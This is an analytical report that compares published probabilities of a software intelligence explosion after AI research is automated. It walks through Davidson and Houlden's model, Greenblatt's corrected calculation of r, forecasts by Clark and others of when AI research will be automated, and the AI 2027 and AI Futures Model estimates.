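| Initial speed of software progress, relative to 2020–2024 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at full automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
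| Returns to parallel labor (λα) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For the initial speed, Davidson and Houlden drew on a survey of five AI researchers, who considered the same automated workforce as the paper. Asked directly, the researchers expected total AI progress to become about five times as fast on average, which corresponds to ten times for software alone. When they estimated each source of the speedup separately, their answers implied 28 times. The growth equation gives about 15 times, because having 30 times as many researchers working in parallel contributes a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast contributes 30^0.5, or 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, 8 times, because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

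To estimate the distance to the limits, they began with the human brain. They assumed that training the first fully automated researchers would take about 10^28 operations, compared with an estimated 10^24 for everything a person learns in a lifetime. Matching human learning would therefore mean reducing training operations by four orders of magnitude, and they allowed for a range of two to six.

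Davidson and Houlden then listed ways to learn more efficiently than people do. The largest is more training data. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, if it gets one per second. By the rules developers use to balance model size and data, the brain is far too large for that amount of data, and correcting this could make learning 10 to 100,000 times more efficient. More relevant and better data, freedom from the brain's physical constraints, better learning algorithms and direct communication between AI systems could each add further gains. The total came to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude, but they lowered the top to 10 because some items might overlap and 14 seemed extremely high.

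The returns to parallel labor affect how quickly the loop speeds up or slows down. In an earlier example with r at 1.2 and λ at 1, each doubling of software took 0.89 times as long as the one before. With the same r and the paper's median of 0.3 for λα, each doubling takes 0.97 times as long, so the acceleration is barely noticeable at first. Even at an r of 1.9, the median among values above 1, software has to double about seven times before the pace of progress doubles. The model can produce very fast progress, but most of the speed in a typical run comes from the initial jump.

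### The 60% and 20% results

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a probability of about 60% that three years of AI progress will happen in one year, and about 20% that ten years of progress will. These main results assume full automation, a constant supply of computation, and that nobody slows the work down to understand what is happening, check that it is safe or assess legal risks. They also assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in recent years.

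Davidson and Houlden also ran two variations. One allows for the time it takes to train new models, which has to shrink as progress speeds up. In the other, the boost from automation arrives gradually.

| Version of the model | 3+ years in one year | 10+ years in one year | 3+ years in four months | 10+ years in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| With retraining | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
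| Gradual start | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

Retraining hardly changes the results. The gradual version starts before the easier improvements are gone, so it uses a median of 1.7 for r and a greater distance to the limits. Its range for r implies a 74% chance that r starts above 1. The probability of ten years of progress in one year is considerably higher in this version, but the probability of three years of progress in one year is almost the same.

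The 60% for three years of progress in less than one year and the 60% for r above 1 are probabilities of different events. Three years of total progress from software alone is equivalent to six years of recent software progress. If r stayed at exactly 1, software progress would need to start at six times its recent speed or faster, and the range for the initial speed gives about a 60% probability of that too. A high starting speed can also make up for a low r. If software progress starts at 16 times its recent speed and r is 0.9, the model still fits three years of total progress into less than one year, though each doubling takes longer than the last. That case would not count as a software intelligence explosion, which is defined as accelerating progress.

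The limits matter much more for ten years of progress. When a reader experimenting with the model removed them, the probability rose from 18% to about 60%, which is roughly the chance that r is above 1. Keeping the limits but setting r to its highest value also gave about 60%, which is roughly the chance that there is enough room for ten years of progress. Keeping r constant until software reached the limits gave 33%, so assuming instead that r falls steadily from the start cuts the probability by almost half, to 18%.

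Davidson agreed with this analysis and added a reason to be more skeptical. If r is 4 and software is 15 orders of magnitude from its limits, r stays above 1 in the model for more than 11 of them. Davidson thought r might well fall below 1 after only a few, because a high r today is weak evidence about returns many orders of magnitude later.

Davidson and Houlden also compared their model with the forecast behind *AI 2027*. In a rough calculation, they gave about a 20% chance to an explosion faster than the median one in that forecast. They placed their view between those of people who doubt that the loop can accelerate for long and people who expect superintelligence within days or weeks. They thought that progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times its recent pace and might be more than ten times, but would not reach 30 times without a completely new approach to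 AI.

### Objections and Davidson's replies

The reader who thought the paper's ranges were too narrow also argued that its 40 pages of equations and simulations would probably make people overestimate the evidence behind them, since important inputs came from asking a few people to guess. Davidson replied that he had interviewed people about how much each kind of improvement might add, then had others review the numbers, and that even this provided some information. If the interviews had turned up no large improvements beyond the brain, he would have expected a smaller explosion. But he removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of its aim.

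Outside evidence on those limits is hard to find. As a precedent for very large gains, another commenter pointed out that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced. He estimated that known physical limits leave room for about six orders of magnitude more operations per unit of energy than the brain achieves, though reversible computing could go further. That limit applies to hardware, so it is little help in estimating how much an algorithm could learn from a given number of operations.

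Another objection was that the model treats better researchers as equivalent to more researchers, even though a few months into an explosion the best AI systems might have ideas that no number of ordinary researchers could have had. Davidson accepted that most of the progress would probably come from better thinking rather than more copies. He explained that the model takes the benefit of a small improvement in ability, which people can observe today, and assumes that each further improvement of the same size will help as much as the last. This doesn't require that enough average people could replace a genius.

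Davidson then checked his median inputs, which implied that ten times as much effective compute in training would make AI researchers about four times as productive. A separate calculation, combining a survey of AI company researchers with an estimate by Greenblatt, gave a factor of only 2.2. Davidson said he might have given too much weight to capability gains. But he also doubted the lower number, because it implied that doubling the effective compute used to train a model would help less than running twice as many copies, which seemed wrong to him. Because an r above 1 depends so heavily on capability gains, this disagreement matters more for the probability of an explosion than the argument about distant limits does.

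The model also does not treat data separately. One reader thought that much recent progress had come from using up existing internet text, which more AI researchers could not replace. Davidson called the lack of careful thinking about data one of the biggest weaknesses of the model, and of most work on the subject. AI systems would have to produce new data themselves, for example by building virtual environments and recording how they completed tasks in them. They would be unlikely to find another source as convenient as the internet, but they might make up for this by producing data that targeted the skills they lacked. If producing this data took a large share of the fixed stock of chips, each doubling of effective compute would add less capability than the model assumes, and the explosion would be smaller.

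## Credences from safety researchers and AI company staff

Davidson and Houlden took their probabilities from a simulation, but most other published probabilities are personal estimates given in forum comments, interviews or newsletters. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has shown more of his working than most. His calculation is short enough to check line by line, and a small change in one input moves the answer across the threshold.

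### Greenblatt's 50% and the arithmetic behind it

In early 2025, Greenblatt wrote, "I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity". By "singularity" he meant an explosion with a gain of more than 500-fold above trend.

He started from four estimates of recent trends:

| Input | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 to 4 times a year | Recent language models; he would have said 3 before DeepSeek-V3 and the first reasoning models |
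| Computation | 4 times a year | Higher spending and better chips |
| Research labor | 1.6 times a year | Twice as much labor after adjusting for quality, raised to the power 0.7 because people working in parallel are less productive than one faster worker |
| Compute share | 0.4 | A guess that researchers with a tenth of the computation would work 2.5 times slower (0.4 is the base-10 logarithm of 2.5) |

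The compute share has the weakest support. When a reader asked who had been polled for it, Greenblatt said he had combined someone else's polls with what people had told him and his own guesses. The reader worried that such polls would overstate labor's importance, because more people work in the areas where labor matters most.

Greenblatt first asked whether doubling research labor would more than double the rate of algorithmic progress. He used one year of data to solve 3.5 = constant × 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, which gives a constant of 1.52. Doubling labor then multiplies progress by 1.52 × 2^0.6, or 2.3. Since this is more than 2, the loop seemed to accelerate.

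A commenter who disclaimed any expertise found the mistake. The constant compares a year of progress with a year of growth in inputs, so it changes with the length of the period, but whether the loop accelerates cannot depend on the unit of time. Measuring the same trends over half a year gives a constant of 1.23 and a final answer of 1.87, which is below 2.

The commenter used growth rates instead. If software and research effort have both grown at steady exponential rates, the extra effort must have exactly offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In the growth equation, that makes λ/β equal to the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort:

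λ / β = ln 3.5 / (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) = 1.25 / 0.84 = 1.5

On a fixed stock of chips only labor can grow, and labor has an exponent of 0.6, so

r = 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9

This is just below the threshold. If algorithms improve fourfold a year instead of 3.5-fold, r is 0.99. Greenblatt accepted the correction.

### The exponent that decides the result

The corrected formula still assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the research labor available from the same chips. If labor actually doubles k times for each doubling of efficiency, r is 0.9 × k, and the loop accelerates if k is above about 1.1.

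Greenblatt's own estimate of k was 1.1. He reasoned that developers find it easier to make an existing level of ability cheaper than to advance the frontier, so an advance that doubles training efficiency might cut running costs by a factor of 2^1.25. Cheaper models also run somewhat faster, by about the cube root of the saving. Weighting extra copies at 0.7 and extra speed at 0.3 gives an exponent of 0.8 on the cost saving, and 0.8 × 1.25 is 1. He raised this slightly because developers could also work directly on speed or output quality. But he thought the 1.25 could plausibly be anything from 0.5 to 2. That range alone would put k between 0.4 and 1.6, and r between about 0.4 and 1.4.

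Two other participants argued for a higher k. One pointed to research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The best human researchers seem to have perhaps ten times as much of it as those at the 90th percentile, despite having almost the same brains and experience. This suggests that AI could far surpass both groups. Greenblatt thought this might raise k to about 1.3, though he had no strong view. Davidson argued that capability gains put k at about 2. Greenblatt adopted that figure, which brings r to 1.8.

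The table applies the corrected formula to each value of k.

| k | Algorithms improve 3 times a year | 3.5 times a year | 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simplest assumption) | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1.1 (Greenblatt's first estimate) | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| 1.3 (with research taste) | 1.02 | 1.17 | 1.29 |
| 2 (Davidson's argument) | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.99 |

The value of k therefore determines the answer, and nobody in the discussion had measured it for AI research. Greenblatt said he had no principled way to estimate it.

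The compute share also affects r. With k at 1, lowering the share from 0.4 to 0.3 raises r to about 1.2, and raising it to 0.5 lowers r to about 0.7. With k at 2, r stays above 1 until the share reaches about 0.6.

### From 50% to 60%

Davidson made other corrections, some upward and some downward, and used several of them again in his August 2025 estimate of r. He also thought the compute share might rise as labor became plentiful, since if researchers thought ten billion times faster, more computation would help a great deal but still more labor would add nothing.

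Greenblatt and Davidson also disagreed about the exponent for parallel work. Greenblatt had used 0.7, and Davidson suggested about 0.4. Greenblatt thought it implausible that a thousand average researchers would achieve only as much as one working 16 times as fast, as 0.4 implies. He could accept 0.4 for smaller changes, such as going from a hundred researchers to a thousand, and put his own median at about 0.55. He also suspected that he and Davidson were using the exponent for different things.

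Greenblatt concluded, "Maybe I'm now at like 60% software-only is feasible given these arguments". The formula alone would support a bigger change. With the uncertainty range Davidson and Houlden later used (a third of the central value to three times it), raising the central r from 0.9 to 1.8 raises the chance that r is above 1 from 45% to 77%. But Greenblatt's event requires a 500-fold gain, which is a stricter condition than r above 1, and the formula leaves out several of Davidson's downward corrections. His 60% is an overall judgment that takes in all of this, and readers cannot calculate it from the inputs.

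An estimate depends as much on how the event is defined as on the arithmetic. In another 2025 discussion, Greenblatt put about 3% on a much more sudden scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 high-end AI chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. The scenario also requires that no larger group has already built powerful AI and that no deliberate slowdown is in force. He put roughly 10% on a sudden jump, worth at least two years of AI progress, before AI research is fully automated. Anyone who uses "intelligence explosion" for scenarios like these could quote Greenblatt as a skeptic.

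### Greenblatt's later estimate of size

In the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt said that once AI roughly matches top human experts at AI research, his median was "something like four or five years of AI progress in a single year".

He estimated that five years of total progress would take about eight years' worth of algorithmic progress, because some of the past gains came from growth in computation. As a check, he considered what a developer could do today with the computation used for GPT-3. He thought the resulting model would be somewhat better than GPT-4, or about as good as the best model of three years earlier. By this estimate, six or seven years of better algorithms had produced roughly the same gains as the first three years of total progress at the frontier after GPT-3.

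His 2025 definition required about five years of algorithmic progress above trend. Eight years of algorithmic progress in one year is seven above trend, and four years of total progress converts to a little over five. His 2026 median estimate therefore exceeds the 2025 threshold, which is consistent with a probability somewhat above 50%. It doesn't establish whether r is above 1, since a high starting speed could produce the same gain. When 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, asked him in 2025 what would determine that starting speed, his "very short answer" was that no one knows.

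The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, had long doubted that a software loop could run so fast. He thought that much recent progress came from human experts, whose worked examples and training tasks AI companies buy. Greenblatt replied that companies spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on computation as on such data. Patel reasonably objected that spending doesn't necessarily reflect importance, since oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it.

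Greenblatt's better argument was that training tasks had improved mainly because developers learned which ones to build, and because AI now does much of the building. He guessed that removing the last two doublings of expert data would have made little difference to AI's ability to do AI research. If he is right, automated researchers could also take over most of the work of improving training tasks.

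Greenblatt was less sure about decisions on very large experiments. A company gets only a few attempts at its biggest training runs, so AI systems would have few chances to practice. Still, he expected skills learned on small experiments to carry over well enough. Patel thought Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that such a speedup was plausible.

### Forecasts that AI research will be automated

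Other widely quoted figures concern only the first step, full automation. Greenblatt has published several such estimates, and in April 2026 he nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. A month later, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a figure about twice Greenblatt's new estimate. Clark (2026) wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 455*, that he had "reluctantly" come to think it likely that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

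| Forecast | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | AI able to automate AI research exists within four years | about 25% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | The same within eight years | about 50% |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | By the end of 2028, a leading company would do better to fire all its human AI researchers than to go back to 2020-era AI | 30% |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | By the end of 2028, firing those researchers would slow progress by only about 5% | about 26% |
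| Clark, May 2026 | By the end of 2028, a frontier model can train its successor autonomously | "60%+" |
| Clark, May 2026 | The same in 2027 | 30% |

Greenblatt changed his estimate because AI agents had become much better at large software tasks whose results can be checked easily and with few resources. When such tasks needed few new ideas, agents could often do work that would take a person months. He had expected them to handle tasks about four times as long as those they managed on METR's standard tests, but the factor seemed to be about 20. However, he found that agents' judgment and research taste were improving more slowly, and these mattered more for the parts of AI research that take many resources to check.

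He called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", and they had moved noticeably towards later dates in the week before he published them. He kept the exact percentages anyway because he expected rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% to make his forecasts slightly worse.

In the April post, Greenblatt also estimates that if the first of the two April milestones arrives before 2035, the median wait for AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task is about 1.75 years. His separate median dates for the two events are about 3.5 years apart. The two figures are compatible because each step has some chance of taking very long, which pushes the later date back. Subtracting one median date from another therefore tends to underestimate how fast a forecaster expects things to move after automation.

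Clark's case rests on a long list of benchmarks. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model, and a person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged a 2.9-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. Agents did less well at fine-tuning small models, achieving about half the improvement that human teams had.

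Clark argued that AI research is mostly methodical engineering, with an occasional new idea such as the transformer. He thought AI could still improve itself without having such ideas, but more slowly. A model could therefore meet his definition by training its successor without help, yet produce improvements too slowly for the loop to accelerate. Greenblatt's 26% is for a more demanding event, in which people have almost nothing left to add, so some of the gap between the two forecasts comes from their definitions.

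Clark gave no probability that progress would accelerate after automation. He wrote that the world would enter a future that is almost impossible to forecast. Axios reported the prediction in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) under the headline "Intelligence explosion", which could easily lead readers to attach the 60% to the wrong event. To get the probability of an explosion, a reader has to multiply Clark's 60% by the probability that automation would lead to one. Using Greenblatt's 60% for that second probability gives 36%, and using a skeptic's 20% gives 12%.

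Sometimes even the first factor is unclear. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research asked how likely they thought this was. Phrases such as "we expect" suggested a probability above 50%, but other statements did not. Redwood Research expected the prediction to be clearly false by the middle of 2027. If so, the failure would count heavily against a forecaster who had given it 80%, but hardly at all against one who had given it 20%.

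### Company scientists who call it possible

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Besides Clark, they included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Chan and colleagues wrote that preliminary evidence suggests a software-driven explosion is possible, and defined it as years of advances compressed into months or less. They gave no probability, but Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they considered such an explosion far from certain.

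Their evidence on diminishing returns points towards an explosion. They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, though two of the three uncertainty ranges extend below 1. They calculate that, if nothing else got in the way, the average of these estimates would make each doubling of training efficiency take 76% as long as the one before. Training efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months, so after nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

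This calculation is conditional, and Chan and colleagues are much less sure whether the condition holds. They call the evidence on computation mixed. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that a software explosion cannot happen. They have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the loop, and no data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

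Google DeepMind's safety researchers had taken a similar position in April 2025 in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They called it plausible that automated research would start a runaway feedback loop and treated this as something a safety plan has to allow for, but they gave no probability either.

"Possible" and "plausible" could mean anything from a few percent to near certainty. A paper with 22 signatories can only include claims they all accept, so this wording may hide real disagreement. Davidson, one of the 22, has published an estimate of about 60% for r above 1. Some of the others could put it at about 6% and still sign.

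The missing probability estimate matters more for some decisions than for others. Chan and colleagues ask governments to require reports on how companies automate their research, which would be worth doing even if an intelligence explosion were fairly unlikely. They also want governments to consider limiting how far capabilities may increase within a given period. Such limits could delay benefits, so the case for them depends more on how likely an explosion is.

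William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025) that AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade even if software alone could not sustain an intelligence explosion.

A stated number also makes errors easier to find than a word like "plausible" does. Greenblatt published a probability with a calculation behind it, so a stranger could correct the calculation and Davidson could say which input looked too low.

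### Selection, commercial interests and unpublished evidence

These people are probably not a neutral sample. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion has a stronger reason to work on AI safety than someone who finds the idea far-fetched, so safety researchers would report high probabilities on average even if the evidence were weak.

Greenblatt's exchange somewhat supports this worry. His original mistake favored an explosion, and a commenter caught it. Selection can influence which value of k feels natural, and k determines the result, though selection cannot change the corrected arithmetic. But Greenblatt published the inputs that let others find the mistake. He also gives low probabilities to the most dramatic scenarios, and his forecast for automation by the end of 2028 is less than half of Clark's. Someone committed to the most alarming conclusion would probably not have published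 these inputs and estimates.

The objection to company staff's forecasts is that staff have a financial interest in them, because investors will pay for the prospect of automated research. Clark mentions a startup, Recursive Superintelligence, that had just raised $500 million to pursue it. This is a reason to discount staff forecasts of automation, but it is less clear that companies gain from predicting an explosion they might not control. Chan and colleagues recommend mandatory reporting, outside evaluators and ways to pause some research, all of which would burden the employers of several signatories. Large companies could probably bear them more easily than small ones, so the recommendations do not rule out self-interest.

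People usually defend estimates from AI company staff by saying that insiders see evidence nobody else has. Insiders do have better data on automation. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, and its staff could see this before outsiders could. But Clark wrote that he based his forecast, the best-known company estimate, primarily on public information, so this argument does little to support it.

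It is weaker still for the second factor. To estimate r properly, researchers would need to know how much each company's algorithms have improved and how each company divides its spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. In 2025 Greenblatt hoped that Epoch AI would collect this kind of data from the companies, but thought the companies were unlikely to provide it. Chan and colleagues were still asking for it in September 2026. Although Chan's co-authors included senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, their paper's estimates of r came from outside researchers who had measured research labor by counting authors on published papers.

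## The estimates behind AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Greenblatt and Davidson inferred r from past growth rates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland instead described a series of future AI systems and estimated how long each would take to produce the next. They published their first results in April 2025 alongside the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain automates its coding in March 2027 and has superintelligence by December.

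### The most likely year and the median

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027, 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year for AGI, and their medians were somewhat later. A scenario has to give one date for each event, and many readers took these dates as medians. The team added a note in November 2025 to correct this.

Co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the scenario. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and changing the text would have been annoying. Lifland's median was later still. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), an updated forecast from the same team, he had expected the scenario's first milestone in 2030.

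The mode comes before the median when a forecaster thinks long delays are possible. If someone gives 20% to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and spreads the other half thinly over the following decades, the median is the end of 2029. The most likely year is 2027, even though there is an 80% chance that the event doesn't happen that year.

### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) is conditional on a "superhuman coder" arriving early, in March 2027 as in the scenario, and assumes that training computation stops growing. Under its definition, a company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its computation to run 30 times as many coding agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Its Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must meet the same standard for all of AI research,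 a much more demanding definition than the one the team now uses.

For each step, they estimated both how long people would need without help from AI and a "progress multiplier", which is how many times faster software improves with AI than without it.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time to the next milestone, people only (80% interval) | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 15% chance of no gap; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 0.3 years |
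| Superhuman AI Researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best person | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 years |
| Superintelligence, vastly better than the best person at every cognitive task | 2,000 | | |

The multiplier rises exponentially between milestones. A rise from 25 to 250 has the same effect as a constant multiplier of about 64, which reduces 19 years of human work to 0.3 years. The last step is equivalent to a constant multiplier of about 600, which reduces 95 years to two months. Each step requires more human work than the one before, but takes less time because the multiplier grows faster than the work required.

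The three medians add up to about nine months, which is how long AI takes to get from superhuman coding to superintelligence in the scenario. The median for the whole transition is longer, about 13 months, because a long delay at any one step delays everything after it. The 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland concluded that AI would "most likely" complete the transition within a year, but their median date of April 2028 suggests that the probability was close to one half, or slightly below it.

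They also asked professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch about the first two steps. Four of them gave a combined median of 0.55 years for the first step, and three gave one year for the second, if a SAR arrived in 2027. Both estimates were longer than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3 years.

### Where the multipliers come from

To get the multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways cheap, fast coding could save computation. A company could run its most urgent project on all its chips (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs and stop failing runs early (1.2 to 2), and test more variables at once (1.1 to 1.5). They adjusted slightly downward because copies of one AI system share blind spots. The product was 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

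For a SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland's same method gave a speedup of 417 times. They thought this was too high and relied on two other methods, which gave 26 and 24. For the first, they imagined the company's researchers working 30 times as fast with the same chips, so that each has a thirtieth of the computation per hour of thinking. They estimated that this would make progress about 7 times as fast. They multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, then roughly halved the result to account for lack of diversity. For the second, they multiplied the tenfold software speedup from the survey that Davidson and Houlden also used by the same 2.5.

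The agreement between 26 and 24 is limited evidence for either figure because both include the factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The 7 depends on the same guess as Greenblatt's compute share, that researchers with a tenth of the computation would work at 40% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland had polled six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was 60%, and lowered it to 40% because work at leading AI companies probably needs more computation. Several published estimates therefore rely on the same few informal polls, and an error in one poll would shift all the estimates that use it in the same direction.

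The human-only times are guesses too. For the step from coder to SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered whether the missing skills would need only new training environments, much more computation, or a scientific advance. For the later steps, they used the growth equation. They assumed that ten years' worth of research would produce an AI equal to the company's median researcher, and that people would need five more years to reach a SAR. Total research effort therefore grows by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years' worth to 15. A superintelligent AI researcher is by definition twice as far above a SAR as a SAR is above the median researcher, so effort has to grow by a factor of 1.5 squared, from 15 years' worth to about 34. The difference is the 19 years in the table.

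This also implies a value for r. If 1.5 times the effort makes AI researchers five times as productive, r is about 4. By the same calculation, r would be 2.3 if people needed ten years instead of five, and exactly 1 if they needed 40.

Davidson's estimate of r at the time was 1.2. He doubled r to account for new capabilities, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought gave them too little credit. They argued that no amount of extra effort with the old method would make up for some improvements. For example, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and never match the best chess programs. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that one scale can measure both efficiency and capability, but it doesn't support any particular value of r.

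The forecast treats the multipliers as exact, so even its very wide intervals leave out a large source of uncertainty. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model replaced this forecast in December 2025. It runs many simulations of AI progress from the present through three stages, drawing the settings at random from each forecaster's ranges.

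The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI system that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The December version uses the length of coding tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests to estimate when this will happen. Automated coding lets the company set up experiments much faster, but the company still has to run them on a limited number of chips. As coding gets faster, a growing share of the delay comes from waiting for experiments, so further improvements in coding help less and less.

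Research taste helps with this problem because a company that chooses better experiments and learns more from each result makes more progress with the same chips. In the second stage, the AI's taste improves until it matches that of the company's best researcher, and the system becomes a SAR. In the third stage, AI does all the research, and its taste may keep improving far beyond the human range.

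The AI Futures Project then asks whether improvements in taste could sustain the acceleration alone, with no further help from coding or extra chips. They can if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding better software. The team measures this by comparing how long successive doublings of research speed take:

b = 2^(1/r − 1)

If b is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The team found that the AI 2027 forecast had in practice used r values of 2.77 and 1.56 at different points, which give b values of 0.64 and 0.78. With Lifland's median settings in the new model, the equivalent r is 0.248 / 0.315, or about 0.79. Each doubling then takes about 20% longer than the last, so taste alone does not sustain the acceleration in his median case.

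### Lifland's probabilities

Lifland's settings cover a wide range on both sides of the threshold. He published the model's results in December 2025, along with his own views where they differed.

| Event | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Taste alone makes each doubling faster | 38% | |
| The same, at least as strongly as in the AI 2027 forecast | 17% | |
| Automated Coder to superintelligence in under one year | 26% | 30% |
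| Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years | 43% | 60% |
| Superhuman coder to superintelligence at least as fast as the AI 2027 median | 38% | |

The two 38% results are for different events. The first concerns the shape of the curve after full automation, regardless of how long the process takes. It is the closest to the probability that r is above 1, which Davidson and Houlden put at 58%, but it excludes whatever better coding would add. The second concerns total speed and allows the stock of chips to keep growing.

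The last three rows are therefore not probabilities of a software intelligence explosion. Lifland raised the three-year probability from 43% to 60% mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He thought these effects could still produce superintelligence within three years if the software loop alone did not.

Of the model's simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a loop stronger than the AI 2027 forecast's median, compared with 17% of all simulations. The settings that bring automated coding early also tend to make taste improve quickly. The AI 2027 takeoff forecast assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027, so it should be faster than a forecast without that condition. Its one-year median is therefore likely too short if automated coding arrives in the 2030s.

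### What separates Kokotajlo from Lifland

Kokotajlo's overall view in December was similar to Lifland's apart from the model settings. He took the model's results and moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones, using a curve he had "just eyeballed". He called the model the best available for an intelligence explosion but trusted it less on takeoff speed than on dates. He also doubted its link between early automation and fast takeoff, because if automation comes late, companies will have far more chips by then, which could make the takeoff extremely fast.

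The setting that matters most for the loop is how quickly an AI's research taste improves. The team measures taste in standard deviations among human researchers, and each forecaster estimates how many the AI gains in a year of progress at the 2025 pace. The other important setting is how much more value the best researcher gets from an experiment than the median researcher does. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published their medians for both in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

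The table's last column is an added calculation that starts from Lifland's December result and changes only the two taste settings, so it is a rough guide to how much those settings affect the loop.

| Forecaster | Gain in taste per year (standard deviations) | Best researcher relative to median | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August 2026 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.21 |
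| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland agree about how much better the best researchers are. They differ on how fast AI will improve. Kokotajlo's figure is 3 and Lifland's is 2.3, which puts them on opposite sides of the threshold. If their other settings are similar, Kokotajlo's simulations probably show an accelerating loop more than half the time. Lifland's probability is probably still below one half but higher than December's 38%. He raised his settings because P-Zero Research evaluated AI research taste and found faster progress than he had assumed.

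Other differences between Kokotajlo and Lifland affect when the loop starts more than how strong it is. For example, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives their median estimates of how long it takes for the length of coding tasks AI can handle to double. Kokotajlo's was 4 months and Lifland's was 4.5. Lifland also adds time for mistakes in the model and for shortages of data. By August, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030.

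The August version forecast a somewhat slower takeoff because it simulated the time a company needs to train a new model before it can use its software improvements. Halstead, the third forecaster, gave a 25% chance that unknown delays would stretch any takeoff to at least six months. All the team's forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

### The argument from research taste

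Kokotajlo and Lifland's case for a powerful loop depends on taste improving far beyond the human range. Some steps in their argument are stronger than others.

The argument starts from large differences in ability between researchers. In the survey of eight researchers, the median answer was that if a company's staff were all at its median level, raising them all to the level of its best would make progress 6.25 times as fast. Research taste alone accounted for a factor of 3.25. These companies already hire selectively, and Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at one of them has 3 to 10 times as much taste as the median AI researcher worldwide.

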